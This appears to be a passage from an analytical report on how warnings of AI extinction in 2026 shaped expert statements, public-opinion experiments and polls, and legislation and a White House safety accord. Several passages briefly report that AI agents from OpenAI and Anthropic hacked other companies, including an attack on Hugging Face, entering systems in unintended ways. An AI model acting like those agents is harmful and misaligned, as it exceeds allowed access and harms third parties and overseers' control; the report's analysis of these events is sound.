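Experts may be the first to play down their own warnings. If Coxon is right, senior people at the laboratories tone down their fears for the press, so their warnings are already weaker by the time any reporter or critic hears them.

Outsiders can't easily verify this because they don't have access to experts' private views. The employees' letter of July 2026, which left out extinction, may be an example. Two months later, some people at the same companies wrote that everyone could die. They may have become more frightened over the summer, or the letter may have been worded so that more colleagues would sign it.

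Weiss-Blatt thinks campaigners soften their language too. She says they saw the public mood turn in favour of AI and began to talk about "national security" and technologies with both civilian and military uses, but still wanted the same laws. She regards this as a trick. A campaigner could answer that officials understand national security and that a rogue system would threaten it. But an official who supports a measure on national security grounds may drop it when those grounds no longer apply, even if the danger of extinction remains.

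Employees who speak up risk their reputations as well as their jobs, because colleagues may think they are hysterical. LeCun called Amodei "deluded" and "crazy" in a single interview, and a junior researcher would find that harder to bear than a chief executive. When Anna Wang of Anthropic supported Coxon, she said she was writing in a personal capacity. Zeteo mocked her for this because she had just named her employer, but without such a disclaimer, an employee risks appearing to speak for the company.

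Legal agreements can also discourage experts from speaking out. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and said it would not enforce the terms. By then some employees had left without saying why, and there is no way to know how many warnings they might have given.

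Experts may also choose mild words sincerely rather than out of fear. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction somewhere between 1 and 30 per cent, and says in an interview that the risk "deserves attention", may be giving an honest summary. People talk more freely among friends than to a reporter, but they also exaggerate more, so what they say in private is not necessarily more accurate. Some employees probably play down their doubts about the danger instead, because a safety researcher who thinks it is overblown may not want to say so to a worried team.

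### What would show that a warning is sincere

Evidence can help us tell a sincere warning from a self-serving one only if an insincere speaker would be much less likely to provide that evidence. Suppose one in five sincere employees would give up valuable shares to speak out, but only one in a hundred insincere ones would. If we begin with even odds, the sacrifice makes sincerity 20 times as likely as insincerity. Telling an interviewer that AI is dangerous requires no such sacrifice, so both kinds of employee might do it, and we learn almost nothing about their sincerity.

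By this test, Coxon's resignation counts for more than Thomas's promise. It would count for less if Coxon had expected the thread to bring him fame or a better job, but he could not have been sure of either.

Statements people made before they had anything to gain are also useful evidence. Dario Amodei co-wrote a paper on AI safety in 2016, five years before he helped to found Anthropic, so he did not invent the concern to promote the company. But that paper was about accidents, so it is little evidence of whether he feared extinction at the time. Internal messages would be better evidence. Much of what historians know about the tobacco industry's intentions comes from company documents released through lawsuits, which showed that executives privately accepted what they publicly doubted. Similar documents from an AI company would make the sales-pitch argument very strong if they showed managers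 joking about the fears they expressed in public, but would show that Coxon was right if the managers were more worried in private.

A statement about extinction in a share prospectus is some evidence that the company takes the risk seriously, because companies can get into legal trouble for misleading investors. But lawyers tend to list every conceivable risk in these documents, including ones that nobody at the company takes seriously.

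A company's support for a law is stronger evidence that it fears AI if the law would hurt it more than its rivals. How it acts when a precaution becomes expensive is also useful evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote, in a passage that Narayanan quotes, that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". A company without that fear could easily publish the same sentence, but it would find the promise much harder to keep if a competitor went ahead first.

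## What the warnings change in public opinion

Experiments can test whether a warning changes people's minds. Researchers show the warning to some randomly chosen people and not to others, and if the groups then answer differently, the warning is the likely reason. An opinion poll can't show this by itself, because respondents have also heard plenty of other news. But most experiments last a few minutes and measure opinions straight afterwards, so they miss the effect of weeks of headlines.

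### The distraction claim

Critics such as Ryan Calo and Kayser-Bril think that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". A week later the *Washington Post* quoted critics who thought people worried about extinction obsess "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how people assess risks in public debate, quotes both.

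If warnings of existential risk distract the public from AI's immediate harms, people who have just read about extinction should worry less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, only about catastrophic risks. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' texts would differ in content rather than style.

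Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter. The table gives the average effect of the extinction headlines. A dash means the article reports no result.

| What people rated | February, 3,000 people | May, 3,000 people | June, 4,800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 (scale of 1 to 5) | – | +0.25 (1 to 5), +0.31 (1 to 10) |
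| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18 (1 to 5) | – | +0.12 (1 to 5), +0.14 (1 to 10) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | – | +0.36 (1 to 10) | +0.07 (1 to 10) |
| Impact of immediate harm | – | −0.42 (1 to 10) | +0.11 (1 to 10) |

An effect of +0.28 is equivalent to 28 people in every 100 moving up one point and the rest not moving. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and they adjusted for the number of tests because testing that many would produce some effects by chance. Only three effects, +0.28, +0.25 and +0.18, remained statistically significant. The headlines thus made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. In February, contrary to the concern that such warnings distract from immediate harm, they also made people more inclined to believe that AI could cause it.

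One result points the other way. In May, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, but the effect narrowly missed significance after the adjustment, and the larger study in June did not reproduce it. In every group, people rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and thought immediate harm more likely.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that reading about one danger makes people forget the other. Hoes put the conclusion cautiously in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

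But on a rating scale, people can express worry about everything at once. Calo's complaint was about finite money and attention, and nobody in these experiments had to divide a budget, fill a front page or choose which bill to debate first. The participants also read the headlines only once. We cannot tell from the experiments how long the effect lasted, or whether a month of such headlines would have added to it or bored people. Kayser-Bril was mainly worried about officials, who may respond differently from paid survey participants.

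### A longer text

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 97 Americans read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. The participants read the packet between January and May 2026 and answered questions before and after.

Afterwards, participants had a clearly more negative view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if views of AI's effect on society had changed than if they had not, a ratio called the Bayes factor. For safety testing, the Bayes factor was 37. Opinions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, and about AI replacing human workers, hardly changed.

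Surprisingly, the result on loss of human control was inconclusive, although most warnings of extinction are about that. The way the researchers asked about it may be the reason. They repeated the same question before and after the reading only for some topics, including AI's effect on society. For loss of control and safety testing, they asked different questions each time, always in the same order. If the later questions on testing invited more pessimistic answers, they, rather than the packet, caused some of the shift on that topic. The researchers also compared the packet's readers only with their own earlier answers, not with the other 718 participants, who read neutral articles.

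Those 718 people took part in the main experiment. Half the articles described AI in human terms, such as "how they think", and the others avoided such language. The wording made little or no difference to readers' opinions. Readers of the two versions held developers about equally responsible for harm, although Garibay-Petersen and colleagues had argued that describing AI as an agent draws attention away from the people who build it. Participants read for only half an hour, so years of exposure to such language might still have an effect.

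### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed the book for 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. About 180 people came. Kestin and Soares were able to match answers from before and after the event for 89 of them, and they report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

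The audience twice estimated the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, choosing from seven ranges and assuming that companies could go on developing AI largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range. Because the ranges are wide, this overstates the change, and the mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most people (54 of the 89) gave the same answer both times, while 29 went up and six went down.

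Those who knew least about the subject moved most.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to engage with the counterarguments, for example that language models learn from human writing and may therefore understand human values better. This is possible, but the 20 per cent is only two people. A simpler explanation that also fits the whole table is that people who had already heard the arguments learned little new. Audience members rated their own familiarity only after the event, when an hour with Soares may have changed how much some of them thought they had known.

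The audience was also far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent agreed with the 22-word statement on extinction, compared with 70 per cent of US voters in a national poll in July 2023 and only about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who choose to attend an evening talk with that title are probably easier than most to persuade.

The bigger problem is that the study had no control group. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had spent an hour thinking about the question, or because they felt they ought to agree with a speaker who had just argued for a high number, although the poll was anonymous. Asking a random half of the audience before the talk and the other half only afterwards would have removed the influence of answering twice, but it would not have separated the effect of Soares's arguments from that of the occasion. A comparison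 group at a different talk could have helped with that. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers, which is another reason for someone else to repeat the study.

An earlier experiment, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four texts. Three were short passages by Stuart Russell, by Bill Joy, who wrote an influential early warning about new technologies, and by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who offered a vivid scenario of the near future. The fourth was a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and only 87 people continued past the reading. Together with the Harvard results, this suggests that warnings mainly influence newcomers, although five minutes of reading is much weaker exposure than an evening with an author.

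### Who gives the warning

Few experiments seem to test whether a warning of extinction from Geoffrey Hinton affects people differently than one from a chief executive or a former employee. Experiments in which participants see experts disagree about the risk are also hard to find. This gap is serious because the social amplification framework predicts that both the source of a warning and the degree of dispute over the risk will matter.

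The nearest good test concerns AI's effect on the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) surveyed 2,142 Americans. Some saw a short text from either a scientist or a journalist that was positive or negative about this effect, while a control group saw no text. Everyone rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

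The rating depended much more on what a text said than on who delivered the message. Positive texts raised it by about 21 points and negative ones lowered it by about 29. A negative text lowered the rating by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from the news. The messenger made a clear difference to only one of the outcomes measured, whether people wanted an AI-enabled fridge.

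Hinton's name may still add something to a warning. The journalist in this experiment was reporting what scientists had found, so both versions relied on scientists' authority. Neither messenger was famous or had given up a job. Readers may also rely more on the speaker when the warning is about superintelligence, because few can judge for themselves whether one would escape control, whereas they can easily picture a data centre's electricity use.

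Less rigorous evidence suggests that some speakers do fail to persuade some audiences. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which people turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they heard it. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

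For the second round, the firm replaced the three executives with an account of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, what had seemed like conjecture now looked real. Several people mentioned *Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, though the new script had referred to Hollywood and science fiction.

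The firm did not assign people to the two scripts at random, and it changed other parts of the message between rounds, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it fits the idea that the summer's security incidents helped Jacob Coxon's warning spread. An experiment could settle the question fairly cheaply by giving everyone the same warning under different names and showing some of them a reply from a sceptic such as Yann LeCun.

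### The polls of September 2026

Several pollsters surveyed Americans in the weeks after Coxon's resignation. In the earliest poll, for *Politico*, the London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online between 13 and 15 September, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Sixty-three per cent saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity: 17 per cent thought this "almost certain", 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent moderate. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none.

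That headline amplifies the poll's findings well beyond what they support. A person can call a risk moderate without being terrified, and "now" implies that fewer people thought so before, which a single poll can't show.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They were hopeful about AI's contribution to science, concerned about jobs, and more pessimistic than optimistic overall.

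At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents, the main subject of warnings like Coxon's.

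### Why the figures do not form a trend

Anyone who puts the year's polls in order of date will see what looks like a huge rise in fear.

| Poll | Whom it asked | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, March 2026 | Americans | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| The Argument, 29 May to 3 June | Registered voters | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
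| *Politico*, 13 to 15 September | Adults | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | Adults | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The second poll, reported in Jain's (2026) *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, surveyed 3,008 voters for the magazine The Argument. Coxon resigned between this poll and Quinnipiac's. The two polls asked different things, so the rise in the share from 27 to 73 per cent may not reflect a change in opinion.

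Suppose Maria thinks all year that there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity. In June she says that extinction is not likely, because 10 per cent is well below half. In September, with the same estimate, she says that she is very concerned, because 10 per cent is a horrifying chance of everyone dying. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) similarly argues that hardly anyone would board an aircraft if the manufacturer's head of safety put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten, even though a safe flight would be much more likely.

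Even a single question about concern is hard to interpret. In 2023 YouGov asked how concerned people were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". A commenter in *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a discussion on a forum for effective altruists, pointed out that some people may consider how likely they think the outcome is, while others may only be saying how terrible it would be.

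Poll results also depend on which answers are offered. Given two options in the *Politico* poll, 48 per cent said that AI was already "good enough" and that development should pause, against 31 per cent who wanted it to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. People who wanted slower progress but not a halt could say so in the Quinnipiac poll, but in the *Politico* poll they had to pick the option closer to their view. CBS News likewise summarised its results as a wish to slow development, not stop it.

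### Liberals and conservatives

YouGov's question about AI ending humanity is more useful for tracking change because the firm has asked about the same fear since 2023. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45 to 44 per cent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

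It is unclear whether YouGov carried out the latest interviews before or after 8 September, so this evidence does not show that Coxon caused the rise. Even if the interviews came later, the rise could have other causes, because the three years between the two figures also included the 22-word statement, much better AI systems, the hacking incidents and an election.

The difference between liberals and conservatives is more informative, since both lived through the same events. Donald Trump has dismissed fears of extinction, and conservatives may have followed his lead. The conservatives in the Engagious groups were also less impressed by what technology executives say. A difference like this fits the framework of Kasperson and colleagues, in which people interpret a risk partly through the groups they belong to. However, some of the change may come from people changing labels, since those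 who call themselves liberal in 2026 are not exactly those who did in 2023.

The size of the partisan gap also depends on the question. In a poll of 18 to 21 September, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, a gap of 24 points, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The gap was only ten points in the *Politico* poll, where 70 per cent of Harris voters and 60 per cent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. The two groups were equally likely to think that outcome almost certain.

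### What a proper comparison needs

To measure how the September warnings changed public opinion, pollsters would need to put the same question, with the same answer options, to similar samples shortly before and after 8 September. Such data are scarce. Our World in Data's *Data update* notes that most surveys of opinion on AI are snapshots, and names two recurring YouGov surveys as among the few exceptions. Neither covers extinction, since one is about workers' fear of automation and the other is about whether robots will surpass human intelligence.

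The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) shows how to track changes in public opinion about AI. The centre asked the same core questions of 1,330 US adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, drawing both samples from a panel recruited by probability methods rather than from volunteers. These results would provide a baseline for a third round in the autumn, though with samples of this size, a change of less than about four percentage points could easily be chance.

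Even with a good baseline, other events may explain a rise in concern after a warning. Americans were already souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres, as Axios observed the day after Coxon's thread. One way to separate the warning's effect is to interview the same people before and after it and compare those who heard it with those who did not. If concern rises from 60 to 70 per cent among people who heard it, and from 40 to 46 per cent among the rest, the general change in mood accounts for about six points of the first group's rise and the warning for the other four. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and people who follow AI news may well have been growing more worried anyway.

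The closest thing to a before-and-after result comes from Quinnipiac, which asked one question in both March and September. In September, 53 per cent thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34 per cent expected more good than harm. These figures had changed little since March, despite a summer of hacking incidents and a month of warnings. The result shows that the warnings did not turn people against AI in general, but it is much weaker evidence of whether people believed Coxon, because a person can find AI useful for writing letters and still have become more afraid that it will kill everyone.

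People can also believe in a danger without giving it priority. In the poll Jain describes, 27 per cent of voters thought extinction likely, but only 6 per cent of all voters listed AI among their two most important issues, so most of those who thought extinction likely put at least two other problems first. Trippenbach and colleagues had found existential risk the least compelling of six themes as a reason to act. Perhaps people who doubt they can do anything about a danger turn to problems they can influence.

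Support for regulation does not show that the warnings have worked, either. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent of Americans said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. But in the first round of focus groups, Engagious found that people supported specific safety rules whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe.

### Experts and the public

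The public is more pessimistic about AI than the people who study it. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), Brauner and colleagues asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the public about 71 ways in which AI might develop. Averaged over all the topics, the risk score was 19 among experts and 35 among the public, and the benefit score was 15 among experts and −5 among the public. These scores are positions on a rating scale, not probabilities. Compared with the public, the experts also thought the developments were more likely to happen within ten years.

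The correlation between how risky people found an AI development and how good they thought it was overall was −0.75 among the public and −0.42 among the experts, where −1 would mean that riskier developments were always rated worse and 0 would mean no such connection. The public therefore tended to see developments as either safe and good or risky and bad, while the experts more often thought a development could be risky and still worth having.

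If that is right, a warning about one danger may lower people's opinion of AI as a whole, as happened in some of the experiments. The Doomsday readers came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society in general. In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, people who read about AI's energy use became more pessimistic about its effect on humanity.

AI researchers and the public seem to differ more on how likely extinction is than on whether it is their main concern. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the risk at 5 per cent, while over a quarter of US voters now think extinction likely. Few people in either group put extinction first. In a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, only 3 per cent of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry.

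Experts also resemble the public in worrying about what people will do with AI. In the Delphi study reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose their three main concerns for the period to 2030 from a list of 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power, chosen by 23.5 per cent. Even the top concern was only about twice as popular as it would have been if the experts had chosen at random (12.5 per cent), so the public will not get one answer about what experts fear most.

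### Distrusting the speaker and believing the warning

In a Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 24 per cent had at least some, including 3 per cent who had a lot. Yet 73 per cent of the same sample shared the fear for human survival that some of those leaders have expressed. Because 74 and 73 add up to 147, at least 47 per cent of the sample must have both distrusted the leaders and shared the fear.

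People can consistently distrust AI leaders and believe their warnings. If a restaurant owner with a bad reputation tells you not to order the fish, you will probably avoid it, because even a dishonest owner would rarely say such a thing about their own food without a reason. The comparison fails for the minority who think that AI companies gain from frightening people. In the *Politico* poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, and 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing.

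People can believe that executives are sincere without trusting them to act well. Someone might accept that Amodei is afraid of AI and think worse of him for that reason, because he is building it anyway. Coxon's thread invited this reaction.

Distrust may cause concern. A powerful technology is more frightening in the hands of people who seem careless or greedy, so a person who has never read a warning could fear for human survival because of who is in charge. Quinnipiac's data could test whether the two are linked. If distrust and concern were unrelated, about 54 per cent of the sample (0.73 × 0.74) would be both distrustful and concerned. A higher figure would suggest that distrust and concern go together, and a lower one that people who distrust the companies are more likely to dismiss the danger.

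## What the warnings change in institutions and policy

A warning can affect policy even if most of the public ignores it, because persuading a few officials may be enough. In the social amplification framework, any resulting rules and institutions are secondary effects. Since 2023, politicians have quoted warnings of extinction from AI, governments have given official roles to people who issued them, and campaigners have helped to write bills. Showing that these things happened is much easier than showing that policy would have been different without the warnings.

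### A quotation in a speech

Ursula von der Leyen (2023), the president of the European Commission, quoted all 22 words of the *Statement on AI Risk* in her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023. She added that AI was "moving faster than even its developers anticipated" and that this left a "narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it.

She also wanted the EU to adopt its AI Act as soon as possible, and called for an international scientific panel on AI like the one that assesses climate change. In the same passage, she offered AI start-ups the use of Europe's supercomputers, which is unlikely to reassure people who think AI is advancing too fast.

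The quotation shows that the warning reached her office, but not that it changed any of these policies. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the statement. The statement more plausibly led to the scientific panel, though she modelled the panel on climate policy and did not credit the statement with the idea.

Kayser-Bril treats her praise for American companies' voluntary rules as a sign that the industry's talk of extinction had worked. The speech gives this reading little support, because she wanted companies in Europe to follow the AI Act's principles voluntarily as a stopgap "before it comes into force". Her later efforts to weaken the Act fit his argument better, but nothing in the speech connects them to the warning.

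### Yoshua Bengio's official roles

Yoshua Bengio signed both the pause letter and the 22-word statement. In October 2024 he became chair of a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Bareis and colleagues note. The code sets out how companies can comply with the AI Act's rules for models like those behind chatbots. Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that governments commissioned at a summit in Britain in November 2023.

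These roles turn people who warn about AI into official assessors of it. As chair of the report, Bengio has to represent experts who disagree with him, which he doesn't have to do when he signs an open letter. The first full edition, published in January 2025, covers bias, fake content and effects on jobs as well as loss of control, and describes expert opinion on loss of control as divided. The role may therefore have softened his message while giving it more authority, since it is more awkward for a government to ignore a report it helped to commission than an open letter.

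It is hard to tell how much Bengio changed the EU's rules. The final code, published in July 2025, lists loss of control as one of four risks that companies must assess. But the preamble to the AI Act, which the EU adopted before he became chair, already mentioned problems of control. Officials may have chosen him because they shared his concern, or because he is one of the world's most cited computer scientists. The working group's drafts and the comments on them would be better evidence of his influence than his position as chair.

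### California's SB 1047

Campaigners influence policy most directly when they help write legislation. According to Bareis and colleagues, the Center for AI Safety co-drafted SB 1047, a California bill that many saw as a prototype for national legislation. It would have created an oversight board, required safety tests and made large AI companies legally liable. Bareis and colleagues call the bill's framing "distinctly alarmist" and object to a passage about models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

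Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 because, he said, it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He then sought advice from a group of experts that included Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. In September 2025 he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A year later California enacted the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products, as Geo News' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules* (2026) reports.

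The Center for AI Safety clearly influenced the text of SB 1047, but the bill did not become law. The later laws revive some of its aims in a milder form. SB 1047 may have influenced them, but they also reflect the advice of experts who had disliked the bill.

### Congress after Coxon's thread

Lichtenberg judged American politicians' response to Jacob Coxon's thread of 8 September 2026 more immediate and bipartisan than any that had followed earlier resignations. Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders announced that he and Representative Greg Casar would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

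Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action, but they wanted very different things. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill, introduced with Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, that would require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Moran urged caution and wrote that "we need AI to flourish".

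Some members wanted action without believing the warning. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. The same member supported a proposed select committee on AI because it would spare the member's staff from studying the subject.

The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the thread with getting three senators with opposing views on AI behind the same legislation, something "a decade of hearings, forums, and vetoed bills hadn't managed". This kind of claim seems too strong, because several of the measures under discussion were older than the thread.

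| Measure | Timing | Content |
|---|---|---|
| House bill by six members from both parties | Proposed in July | Independent security audits of the most powerful models |
| Senate bill by John Thune and Amy Klobuchar | Planned by July | Rules on "catastrophic risks" |
| California's auditing law | Enacted on 9 September | Rules for independent auditors |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Announced after the thread | A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence |

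Coxon posted the thread only a day before the governor signed California's auditing bill, so it cannot have inspired the bill, which the legislature must already have passed. The thread may have made the Senate bill more urgent, since Geo News reports that the alarm put pressure on Thune and Klobuchar. An earlier warning, such as the employees' July letter, could also have influenced the older bills.

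House leaders were in no hurry. The House was due to sit for only four more days before the midterm elections on 3 November, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a data-centre bill. Many Democrats talked about regulating AI in 2027 if they won a majority.

### Trump and the "hoax"

On 14 September, two days after Dario Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown, President Donald Trump wrote that the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX". He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) describes the posts as a response to calls by Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk for more government oversight.

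The warnings therefore influenced what President Trump talked about, but he used his posts to attack them. According to Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, he put them in the same category as climate change and the investigation into his links with Russia. His adviser David Sacks and the co-hosts of a podcast had already suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected to the election season. For Trump's supporters, believing Coxon now meant disagreeing with the president.

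Not all Republicans agreed with Trump. More than a dozen of the party's lawmakers told the broadcaster MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reports that others thought the companies were after money. In October Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of taking an "alarmist approach" before Anthropic's share sale, according to Stan's *‘Panic-inducing’* (2026).

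The charge of greed conflicts with Trump's own argument. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant this as a reason for suspicion, but if the rules would ruin the companies, their leaders are probably not asking for them out of greed. Both criticisms could be right only if the executives expected to profit from calling for regulation and never expected it to be enacted.

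### A voluntary accord

On 29 September, Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. He called it "morally binding". The accord provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies also promised to try to stop their AI tools from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

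Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" and credited Trump. The accord mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Reuters reported in December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

In November, Trump became more willing to discuss AI rules but did not commit himself to a law. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) appeared six days after the midterms. 财联社's *AI安全之争持续发酵，特朗普再谈AI* (2026), from a Chinese financial news service, adds that he was willing to work with Democrats on safeguards but did not want the safeguards to make the United States fall behind. Later that month he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation",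 Bloomberg reported.

Congress had not passed one either. By 4 December its members had put forward three major proposals on the most advanced AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* in Transformer, an AI policy publication. All three, including Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Of these measures, those limits come closest to what the laboratory employees had asked for in July.

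### Did the experts' words matter?

The warnings were only one of several pressures on politicians that autumn. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had hacked other companies, communities across the country were opposing data centres, and the midterms were approaching. The Straits Times mentions all of these in its report on the accord.

The accord's text suggests that it was a response to the hacking. Its promise about unintended access closely matches what OpenAI's agents did in July, and would make sense even if nobody had mentioned extinction. The accord does not include the slowdown that Amodei had called for two weeks earlier. A policy is better evidence of a warning's influence if it contains something that only those giving the warning had asked for.

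Opposition to data centres had also changed policy independently of warnings of extinction. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction, according to Lichtenberg. Leubsdorf (2026) notes in *Trump's adamant AI stance* that Texas's governor, Greg Abbott, was in a tight race for re-election. Trump could not easily dismiss the opposition as a Democratic invention, because 47 per cent of Republicans shared it in a September poll that Stan (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*.

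The effects of the elections are harder to separate from those of the warnings. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) argue in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* that Trump was losing support because of his position, and cite a poll in which 60 per cent of voters thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers. If politicians feared those voters, the warnings may have influenced policy through the election. But Trump's tone changed most clearly after the vote, when he no longer needed to win it.

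The attack on Hugging Face made the fears of Amodei and Coxon more believable, and they explained to the public why the attack might matter for human survival. If neither the attack nor the warnings would have produced the accord alone, it makes no sense to assign each a percentage of the causation.

Outside investigators had published their findings about the attack in August, but the rush of statements from Congress came in the two days after Coxon's thread. The thread probably explains why so many members spoke when they did, but much less about what they proposed, since several already had a bill or an idea of their own.

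OpenAI's behaviour raises the same problem. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking. After Coxon's public warning, Altman told employees that OpenAI was open to slowing development, and he later postponed its share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions". Public warnings may be harder to ignore than private ones, but the hacking happened between the internal warnings and Coxon's, and it would have given Altman a reason to change course even if Coxon had said nothing.

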